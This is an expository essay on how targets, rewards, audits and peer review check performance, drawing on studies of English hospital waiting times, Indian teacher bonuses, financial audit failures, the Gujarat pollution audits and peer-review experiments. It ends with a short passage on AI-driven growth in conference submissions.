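In 2000 the English government announced limits on how long patients could wait for planned hospital treatment, starting at 18 months and falling in steps to six by the end of 2005. It published each hospital's results and could dismiss managers who failed. Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999 and did not adopt these penalties. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared how waits changed in the two countries, on the assumption that they would otherwise have followed similar trends.

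The targets reduced the average wait by about 13 days. For patients who waited longer than 90% of the others, the reduction was 55 days. Hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment. Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals achieved this by neglecting other work. Emergency admissions did not fall, patients did not go home sooner, and the death rate within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points more than in Scotland.

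Hospitals manipulated their waiting lists to some extent. For each extra percentage point of patients on its list who were about to exceed the limit, a hospital suspended about 2% more patients from the list and removed nearly 3% more. Propper and colleagues think this was either sensible management or too small to affect patients' health overall. But their measures mostly covered deaths among treated patients, and would not have detected 25 people losing their sight while waiting for a follow-up appointment. The results are therefore good evidence against widespread harm but do little to rule out harm of that kind.

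A randomised trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh gives stronger evidence that rewards can work. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports results from 300 rural primary schools. In 100 schools, each teacher's bonus depended on her own pupils' gains in mathematics and language. In another 100 it depended on the whole school's gains, and the rest paid no bonuses. The average bonus was about 3% of a year's salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in the other schools. The average of those two gains would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

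Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned nothing extra. This is the opposite of what happened in the invented example. Teachers did not attend more often, but they taught more when they were there. Other schools in the same project received an extra teacher or a grant for materials instead. Their pupils gained less than half as much, even though the bonuses cost about 25% less than the extra teachers and grants.

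The result may not apply elsewhere. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite a trial in Kenya in which test scores rose but pupils did not keep the gains after the bonuses stopped. They also cite trials in New York and Tennessee that found no effect on learning.

### When rewards help

A reward is safer when workers have little unmeasured work to neglect. Around the time of the Andhra Pradesh trial, a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were teaching. A teacher who spends only two hours a week on reasoning can drop at most two hours, however large her bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman add that good teaching and exam preparation may be more alike in India than in some other countries. If so, teaching to the test does less damage there.

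How a reward depends on the measure also matters. Bevan and Hamblin cite a study of people in Scotland whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and whom an ambulance reached within 14 minutes. About 6% survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that arrival within eight or five minutes would have raised this to 8–10%. Every minute saved helps, but the English target counted a response as a failure if it took one second longer than eight minutes. Chicago's pass mark had the same fault. People rewarded for meeting a threshold are tempted to alter the cases that just miss it, and have no reason to improve the rest. The bonuses in Andhra Pradesh instead rewarded gains by pupils at every level.

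Measures without consequences avoid most of these problems, but they may not achieve much. In a Wisconsin study, researchers published a comparison of the quality of care at one group of hospitals, gave a second group its results privately and gave a third no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups, mainly because managers worried about their reputations. But a reward or penalty strong enough to change how people work is usually strong enough to make some of them cheat.

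If nobody can measure an important part of the work, a fixed wage may be the best an employer can do. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the job, so that one teacher earns a bonus for teaching basic skills and another teaches reasoning for a fixed wage. This works only if the two can be taught separately.

Figures are also more reliable when they don't come from the people under pressure. In 2004–05, English hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Patients may misremember, but they had less reason than managers to misreport the time. Bevan and Hood recommend auditing the data regularly, making random visits and keeping some details of an assessment secret until it is over.

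Catching an organization altering its records may not stop it from doing so again. Inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders for altering response times. According to Bevan and Hamblin, auditors later found that its control room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. This was up to three years after the inspectors' report, and the service was under new leadership.

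## Financial audit as an outside check

A company's managers write its accounts, which often affect their bonuses and the company's share price and bank loans. This gives them the same temptation to improve the figures as the English hospitals that timed their own emergency patients. Most countries therefore require large companies to hire an outside accountant, called an auditor, to examine the accounts and publish an opinion on them.

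### What an audit opinion asserts

In the usual opinion, auditors state that a company's accounts present its finances fairly "in all material respects", under a named set of accounting rules. A misstatement is material if it could change a reader's decision, such as whether to buy the company's shares. As a rule of thumb, auditors often start with a threshold of 5% of pre-tax profit. For a company that earned €40 million before tax, they would plan to catch errors that add up to €2 million or more, and would worry little about a single small error such as a missing receipt. They claim reasonable assurance, meaning high but not absolute confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement.

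An auditor only checks whether a company's accounts follow the rules, so a company that loses money and reports the loss correctly deserves a clean opinion. Many readers mistake a clean opinion for a sign that the company is healthy. If the auditor doubts that the company can survive another year, she has to say so. If the accounts break the rules, she can qualify her opinion or reject the accounts as a whole. If the company does not give her enough evidence, she can decline to give an opinion.

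An auditor cannot look at every transaction, so she picks a sample and traces each one to other evidence, such as a customer's signature on a delivery note. She watches staff count the stock. She also writes to banks and customers, who tell her directly what they hold or owe.

### How much checking is enough

To decide how much to test, auditors use the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

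Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts that contain a material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own safeguards, such as a rule that two people approve each payment, fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it too.

Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. She cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%, and she thinks the company's controls would catch half of all material misstatements, so control risk is 50%. This gives

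detection risk = 5% / (100% × 50%) = 10%,

so her tests may miss one material misstatement in ten.

This figure determines her sample size. Suppose the accounts show that customers owe €60 million, but €2 million of that is from invented invoices. If she picks individual euros at random and checks the invoice each belongs to, every pick has a 1 in 30 chance of landing on an invented invoice. The chance that all *n* picks miss is (29/30)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 10% after 68 picks.

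| Control risk | Permitted detection risk | Picks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no useful controls) | 5% | 89 |
| 50% | 10% | 68 |
| 20% | 25% | 41 |

Good controls can therefore save the auditor more than half of this work. But she estimates the risks by judgement, and the controls are worthless if the chief executive can order staff to ignore them. If she assumed a control risk of 50% at such a company, her real audit risk is 10%, twice her target. The calculation also holds only if she recognises an invented invoice. If the company has forged the delivery notes as well, she could check every invoice and find nothing wrong.

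### How failures added procedures

Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required companies to appoint auditors, who could be shareholders with no training in accounts. Parliament made audits optional in 1856. The City of Glasgow Bank collapsed in 1878, and its accounts turned out to be false. Parliament then made audits compulsory again for banks that took limited liability, and in 1900 for all registered companies.

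In 1896 the Court of Appeal had to decide how thoroughly an auditor must check a company's accounts. The manager of the Kingston Cotton Mill had overstated its stock for years, and the auditors had accepted his signed figures. They could have caught him by adding the year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracting what the mill had used. The court still found that they had done their duty. Lord Justice Lopes wrote that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and could trust the company's staff if nothing aroused suspicion.

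In 1938, American auditors still took managers' word for how much inventory a company held. That year, the president of the drug company McKesson & Robbins turned out to be a convicted swindler living under a false name. He and his brothers had invented a trade in drugs stored in Canadian warehouses. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in assets did not exist. Of that, $10 million was inventory and $9 million was money supposedly owed by customers. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had followed ordinary practice, which did not require them to visit the warehouses or write to the customers. In 1939, the American accountants' institute made both steps standard.

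Inspecting stock has limits too. In 1963 lenders discovered that a New Jersey trader's salad oil tanks contained mostly water with some oil floating on top, even though inspectors had repeatedly dipped the tanks to check their contents.

The energy company Enron, which collapsed in December 2001, relied more on optimistic estimates and complicated deals with partnerships it had set up than on imaginary goods. It recorded the expected profit on long contracts as soon as it signed them, including more than $110 million from a video service that never got beyond a small trial. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's technical experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from work on Enron.

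Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards and inspect auditors' work, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator. Until then, accounting firms had reviewed one another's work.

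### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard, a German payments company, claimed to have €1.9 billion in trustees' accounts at Asian banks, about a quarter of its total assets. Confirming a bank balance is one of the easiest tasks in auditing. But the Financial Times reported in 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 Wirecard's auditor, EY, had not asked a bank in Singapore directly about the money, and had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. The money was later supposedly moved to two banks in the Philippines, but in June 2020 both banks said the account documents were fake. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later.

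EY gave Wirecard clean opinions for about ten years. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other companies of public interest. A better standard would probably not have helped. Auditors had known for generations how to check a bank balance, but no one made sure that EY had done it.

### What inspections of auditors find

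The PCAOB's inspectors do this for auditors of American listed companies. They record a serious deficiency when an auditor has signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
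| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| All four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market by value. Smaller firms do worse in inspections. Across all the firms it inspected in 2024, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed. Inspectors also found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

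A deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) lists eight deficient audits out of 64, but the inspection had not shown KPMG's opinion to be incorrect in any of them. Inspectors often cannot tell whether an opinion is correct, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company has published, and have no direct access to the company's managers or books.

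The rates also don't apply to audits in general. Inspectors picked 48 of the 64 KPMG audits because they looked risky, and examined only part of each one. They picked 12 at random and found no serious deficiency in any of them. That result is encouraging, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, it is compatible with a serious deficiency rate as high as 22%.

The trend is also hard to interpret. In her 2024 statement *Part I.A. Like It's 1999*, SEC Commissioner Peirce noted that the Big Four's deficiency rate had risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022. She asked whether the deficiencies were serious or whether inspectors were fixating on "foot-faults", or minor technical breaches. It seems unlikely that audits got so much worse in two years and then so much better in the next three. Some of the change may come from changes in what inspectors looked at and how strict they were.

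George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for twelve years, suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement in 2025 at 1 in 14,000. He thinks the PCAOB's board or the SEC may have struck out inspectors' proposed findings. The law keeps such decisions secret, and he admits that he is speculating. Ruling out chance does not show whether the cause was leniency, better audits or an easier selection of audits to inspect, and the PCAOB warns that the mix it inspects often changes from year to year.

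The audit regulator, the PCAOB, has become weaker politically. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman, the retired EY partner Demetrios Logothetis, and replaced all but one of the other board members (SEC, 2026). The SEC also cut the board's budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million (SEC, 2026). The board has since approved $350 million for 2027, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026). *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that in August the board was planning to close the office that represents investors.

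### How many frauds audits miss

Inspections cannshow how often auditors miss a fraud, because nobody has a list of the frauds that remain hidden. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found a way to estimate how many there are. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who had no past opinions to defend and good reason to examine the accounts closely. Regulators and journalists were suspicious of these companies too. If this scrutiny exposed most of the frauds at these companies, comparing their rate of exposure with the rate elsewhere shows what share of fraud normally comes to light.

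Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected, by auditors or anyone else, and that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The estimated fraud rate relies on evidence from Andersen's clients and would be too high if they had been unusually dishonest, though the researchers found little sign of this. In earlier work on large frauds that had come to light, they credited auditors with exposing about 10%, fewer than employees or the media.

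### When the audited party pays

An auditor who refuses to approve a company's accounts may lose the company as a client. Since 2002, American law has required a committee of outside directors to hire a listed company's auditor, but the company still pays the auditor's fee.

Defenders of this arrangement point out that a large audit firm has thousands of clients and would be foolish to risk its reputation for one of them. Andersen's collapse shows how much a firm can lose. But the partner in charge of an audit may depend heavily on one client. In a June 2026 speech, *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Logothetis cited reports that Andersen found it harder to enforce its standards because its partners had gained stronger financial incentives of their own and its local offices had gained more independence.

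It is hard to tell from company audits how much the payment matters, because nearly all auditors are paid the same way. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid an auditor, who measured its smoke and waste water and reported to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tried a different arrangement, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

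The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half were randomly chosen for the new arrangement, which ran for two years.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of factories soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants again.
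4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Engineers took readings there too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with actual chimney emissions.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' figures bunched just below the limit, as some English ambulance times had at eight minutes. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit.

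Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully on factories where the central fund paid them than on factories that paid them directly, so the difference was not due to their skill or character.

The factories under the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations across the pollutants. The heaviest polluters made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator rarely punished anyone else. Gujarat made random assignment part of its rules in 2015.

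The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect their reports, but it changed too many things at once to isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment. Repeat measurements may have mattered as much as either. Smoke measurements are easy to repeat, because a second engineer with the same instrument should get a similar reading. A second financial auditor could recount a company's cash, but might reasonably disagree with the first about the value of its patents. These limits matter for copying the scheme elsewhere, including for audits of AI companies.

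### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The main American agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), by John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While only Moody's charged borrowers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After it switched, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The rise occurred among bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where a conflict of interest would have the most effect.

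By 2006 the credit rating agencies earned much of their income from rating securities backed by pools of home loans. A few banks created most of these securities and could take their business to another agency if they disliked a proposed rating. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83% of them.

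Even an unpaid agency might have got these ratings wrong, because they were forecasts and depended on how likely loans were to default together. Suppose a security pays in full unless more than 20 of 100 loans default, and each loan has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the loans default independently, the security fails about once in 1,200 cases. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance of a housing slump, and 40% of loans default in a slump but only 2.5% otherwise. The average default rate is still 10%, but the security fails in every slump, or one time in five.

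House prices had not fallen across the whole United States since the 1930s, so the rating agencies had little data on how loans performed in a nationwide slump. Inspecting the loans could not have supplied that data. It could have revealed that many borrowers had overstated their incomes, but the agencies generally relied on the banks' information without checking it.

### Power's audit society

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that the spread of auditing changes organisations as well as checking them. Starting in the 1980s, British governments extended auditing beyond company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An organisation that expects an audit has to give the auditor something to examine, so it writes down procedures, appoints people to monitor them and records the monitoring. The auditor cannot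 judge every lesson or operation, so she examines these controls instead. She may confirm that a university has a system for reviewing its courses without anyone outside learning whether the teaching is good.

The PCAOB is now moving in this direction. Logothetis wants inspections to focus mainly on each audit firm's quality control system, and to use individual audit files to corroborate how that system works. A new standard for these systems takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). Inspectors would then be examining how an audit firm checks its own auditors, who in turn check a company's controls over its accounts.

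Logothetis's argument for the change is reasonable. A few dozen files that inspectors did not select at random reveal little about a firm's other audits, while a weakness in the firm's quality control system can affect all of them. But auditors under pressure may ignore a system that looks impressive on paper, which is the ceremonial compliance that Meyer and Rowan described. Another concern is that the law bars the PCAOB from publishing its criticisms of a firm's quality control if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Logothetis says he does not intend to make reports less transparent and that file reviews will continue.

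In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) takes up three weaknesses that critics had found in his argument: it focused on Britain, it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", and it offered no mechanism to explain why auditing persists and spreads. The second is probably the most damaging, because researchers who pick cases because auditing took over cannot use them to show how often that happens.

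Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, argues that staff who repeatedly produce records for auditors come to treat those records as plain facts about performance, even if they know how much the records leave out. They then start keeping new records that nobody asked for. He accepts that this can do good, because recording something such as diversity or safety can get an organisation to take it seriously.

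Experiments have since found that audits can improve the work itself, as in Gujarat. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Officials in randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate their actual cost. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, though officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives. Power's argument therefore seems strongest where nobody can physically inspect the results, as in a university.

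### What an audit can establish

Audit works best on claims that something exists, that an amount is right, or that a company followed a definite rule. An outsider can count lorries, ask a bank for a balance, or compare a payment with the contract that required it. When auditors miss a false claim of this kind, they usually failed to look or relied on evidence the company could forge. More careful work and more independent auditors would prevent many of these failures.

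Estimates are harder to check. Suppose a company expects a factory to earn €10 million a year for 20 years. At an interest rate of 7%, those earnings are worth €106 million today, and at 9% they are worth €91 million. The difference may be several times what the auditor considers material, yet both rates can be defensible, and the earnings are also a guess. She can check the arithmetic and reject wild assumptions, but she cannot confirm the value. In 2025, inspectors found that inadequate testing of estimates was among the most common failings at BDO and Grant Thornton.

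Auditors do not usually give an opinion on whether a company's decisions were prudent. KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank on 24 February 2023, and the bank collapsed two weeks later. It had put about $91 billion into long-term bonds, and rising interest rates had cut their market value by about $15 billion, nearly as much as the bank's entire capital. Accounting rules let a bank value such bonds at cost if it plans to hold them until they mature, and the accounts disclosed the lower market value. Critics think KPMG should at least have warned that the bank might not survive the next year, but such a warning would not have addressed whether buying the bonds was prudent.

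A financial audit also doesn't assess whether the money was spent on the right thing. If a charity reports that it spent €2 million on 400 wells, an auditor can trace the payments, visit a sample of the wells, and confirm that they exist and cost what the charity says it paid. Whether the villages needed wells more than a clinic is a question for the charity's donors and the villagers, and the accounts contain almost nothing to help them answer it.

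## Peer review as a check on research

A charity's accounts cannot show whether wells improve villagers' health more than a clinic would, but published research might. Most journals put a study through peer review before publishing it. They send it to two or three researchers in the same field, called referees or reviewers, who advise the editor whether to accept it. A referee usually has much less evidence to work with than an auditor does, though many readers take "peer-reviewed" to mean that experts have confirmed the findings.

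### What a referee sees

Suppose a manuscript reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial with 200 patients. A referee can judge whether the trial's design supports the conclusion, notice that a table doesn't add up, and point out earlier work that the authors missed. She usually cannot tell whether the nurses took the readings properly, whether the authors dropped 30 patients whose readings weakened the result, or whether the patients existed. An auditor in her position would write to the clinic to check. The 2008 commentary *(Errors in statistical tests)3* pointed out that reviewers seldom have the data or computer code behind an analysis, and would not realistically have time to check them.

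A study can also be wrong without containing any mistake that a referee could find. Suppose 20 laboratories each test a drug that does nothing, and each counts its result as positive if chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time. On average, one of the 20 will get a positive result. If only that laboratory writes a paper, the referees will see a well-run trial of a drug that seems to work.

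### How refereeing became standard

Henry Oldenburg started the first scientific journal, the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, in 1665 and chose its contents himself. A committee of the Society took over in 1752, and for the next two centuries the journal carried a notice that the Society did not vouch for the facts or the reasoning in its papers. Many scientists nevertheless believe that peer review dates from 1665. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces this belief to a 1971 article by the sociologists Harriet Zuckerman and Robert Merton, who had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's letters.

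In 1831 the scholar William Whewell proposed that two Fellows of the Royal Society should write a public report on each paper. He and the mathematician John Lubbock reviewed the first paper, and disagreed about it so strongly that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The Society continued to ask for reports but kept them confidential, and authors did not see their referees' reports until the early twentieth century.

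Refereeing remained optional for another hundred years, and was rare outside Britain and America. In 1936 the editor of the American journal Physical Review sent Albert Einstein a referee's comments on his paper, which denied that gravitational waves exist. Einstein replied that he had not authorised the editor to show the paper to anyone, and took it elsewhere. The referee was right, and Einstein changed his conclusion before the paper appeared.

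The journal Science began sending papers to outside referees in the 1950s because its editorial board could no longer keep up with submissions. Nature did not require outside review until 1973 (Baldwin, 2015, *Credibility, peer review, and Nature, 1945–1990*). Baldwin thinks scientists came to see refereeing as essential because of American politics rather than workload. In the mid-1970s, members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation for funding frivolous research and demanded more control over its grants. At hearings in 1975, scientists defended their independence by arguing that review by colleagues was essential to science. Around the same time, Americans began to call refereeing "peer review".

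Editors and learned societies mostly used referees to protect their reputations and save time, long before anyone treated a referee's approval as a sign that research was correct. Peer review may still be good at checking correctness, even though its inventors did not intend it for that, and researchers have tested how well it works.

### Trials with planted errors

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, these reviewers commented on two of the weaknesses. None found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to the number of weaknesses they commented on.

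*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial at the same journal, in which 607 reviewers received three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training between papers, but it had little effect. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

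Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who did not recommend rejection had noticed fewer errors than those who did. The less worrying explanation for these numbers, that reviewers stopped looking once they found a fatal flaw, therefore seems unlikely. The error reviewers spotted most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which can ruin a trial, yet fewer than 40% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection had noticed it.

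Editors rarely rely on one reviewer, and several reviewers together find more errors than one alone. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding each major error (2.58 out of 9), and they work independently, the chance that three reviewers all miss a particular error is 0.71³, or about 36%. Together they would find between five and six of the nine on average. They probably find fewer in practice, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors, much as separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes.

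### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences on machine learning, a field that publishes mainly through conferences. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of the submitted papers to two separate committees without telling either what the other had decided. The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The table combines figures from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023).

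| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Both committees accepted the paper | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted it | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted it | 101 | 580 |
| Total | 166 | 882 |

The committees disagreed on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021. Most of their agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. If the 2021 committees had accepted the same share of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on 35% of them.

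In 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, but accepted only about 15% of those that the other rejected. These figures fit a simple model in which 54% of papers would fail with any committee and each of the remaining 46% has an even chance of acceptance by each committee. Under this model, the committees would disagree on half of that 46%, both accept a quarter and both reject a quarter, which almost exactly matches the results. Real papers surely vary more than this. But the model includes no papers that every committee would accept, so an acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is better than one that was narrowly rejected.

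Being more selective would not help. One committee picked 29 of the 882 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but they agreed on only three.

Careless reviewing is probably not the main cause of the disagreement. The 2021 organisers also asked co-authors to rank their joint papers, and the co-authors disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. Conscientious reviewers can value different things. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for some reviewers being harsher than others, about half the variation in scores came from opinions that a paper's other reviewers did not share.

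They also warn against aiming for consistency alone. Two committees that accepted whichever papers had the most references would agree perfectly and choose badly.

### Attempts to repeat published findings

The most direct way to check whether a published result is true is to repeat the study. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported repeating 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect (one that chance would rarely produce), compared with only 36% of the repeats.

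In a much larger project covering the social sciences more widely, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat 274 findings from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Their samples were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size. They found a significant effect in the same direction for 151 of the 274 findings, or 55%. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports that success rates were similar across economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Laboratory biology may be no better. In 2025 a coalition of 56 Brazilian laboratories reported that between 15% and 45% of its repeats of 47 biomedical experiments succeeded, depending on the definition of success.

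Whether a study counts as replicated depends heavily on the definition of success. Suppose a study finds that a course raises test scores by 10 points, and a larger repeat finds a rise of 2 points that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The repeat succeeded if the course only has to have some effect, but not if the effect has to match the first study's claim. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen definitions and got success rates from 29% to 75%.

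*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) shows that one original study and one repeat often provide too little information to judge a particular finding with confidence. López-Nicolás combined the results of each pair, corrected for journals' preference for positive results, and found evidence of some effect in 59% to 81% of cases. These effects were usually much closer in size to the repeat's than to the original's. Many of the original findings therefore seem to have been exaggerated rather than entirely false.

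These rates don't show how well referees did their job, because nobody has repeated a comparable set of rejected studies. Referees and editors helped considerably if only 30% of submitted findings would have held up, compared with 55% of published ones, but they made no difference if the share among submissions was already 55%.

### Four jobs that people expect of peer review

Peer review serves at least four purposes. Most of this evidence concerns only one or two of them, though critics sometimes conclude from such results that journals should abolish peer review.

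Reviewers seem reasonably good at filtering out weak work. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and that later appeared elsewhere. Those that reviewers had scored lower received fewer citations. Citations measure influence rather than truth, and low scores may have pushed some papers into journals that fewer people read. However, two committees that independently reviewed a sample of that year's submissions also agreed fairly well about which papers to reject.

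Peer review can also improve papers, as it did Einstein's. Two studies found that papers became more readable and reported their methods more fully after review, though both covered too few journals to support a general conclusion. The trials with planted errors measured how many faults reviewers noticed, and authors can correct the faults they are told about. An author who corrects three of nine major errors has a better paper.

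On the evidence, peer review does worst at certifying research, the job that matters most to outsiders. A reader who takes publication as a guarantee assumes that reviewers found nearly every serious error, but a typical reviewer finds fewer than a third. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* describes a growing expectation that the scientific literature should be a database of established knowledge rather than a collection of research reports. Peer review was never designed to make the literature that reliable, and on present evidence it doesn't.

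Researchers also use peer review to decide what to read. Among the 414 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had no detectable relationship with citations seven years later. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Still, someone who read only the highest-scoring papers would apparently have found no more influential ones than someone who picked the same number of accepted papers at random.

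### The proof that referees could not certify

Referees can struggle to certify a result even in mathematics, where authors set out all their evidence on the page. In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual stack of oranges, which fills about 74% (π/√18) of the space. In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof that combined hundreds of pages of argument with long computer calculations.

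The Annals of Mathematics gave the proof to twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published the paper in 2005.

Hales was not satisfied with 99% certainty, so he set out to have a computer check every step of the proof. He and his colleagues finished in 2014, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. The work took about 20 work-years and produced around 500,000 lines of proof, according to The Indian Express.

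The referees understood the proof of Kepler's conjecture far better than any proof assistant could, but they were checking thousands of similar cases by hand, and people get tired and lose their place. Software avoids those lapses, though readers still have to confirm that the formal statement matches Kepler's conjecture. A referee for the blood-pressure trial can't rely on software in the same way, because no proof assistant can establish that 200 patients took the drug.

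### What AI has changed

NeurIPS received 1,678 papers in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a review committee of 28,000 people. The field was already growing quickly, so AI is probably not responsible for all of the increase, but it has made papers much easier to write.

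AI can also write papers that get past referees. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI, with the organisers' permission, submitted three papers written entirely by its software to a workshop at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and the company withdrew it as agreed. The standard for acceptance was fairly low, since workshops accept a larger share of papers than main conferences do.

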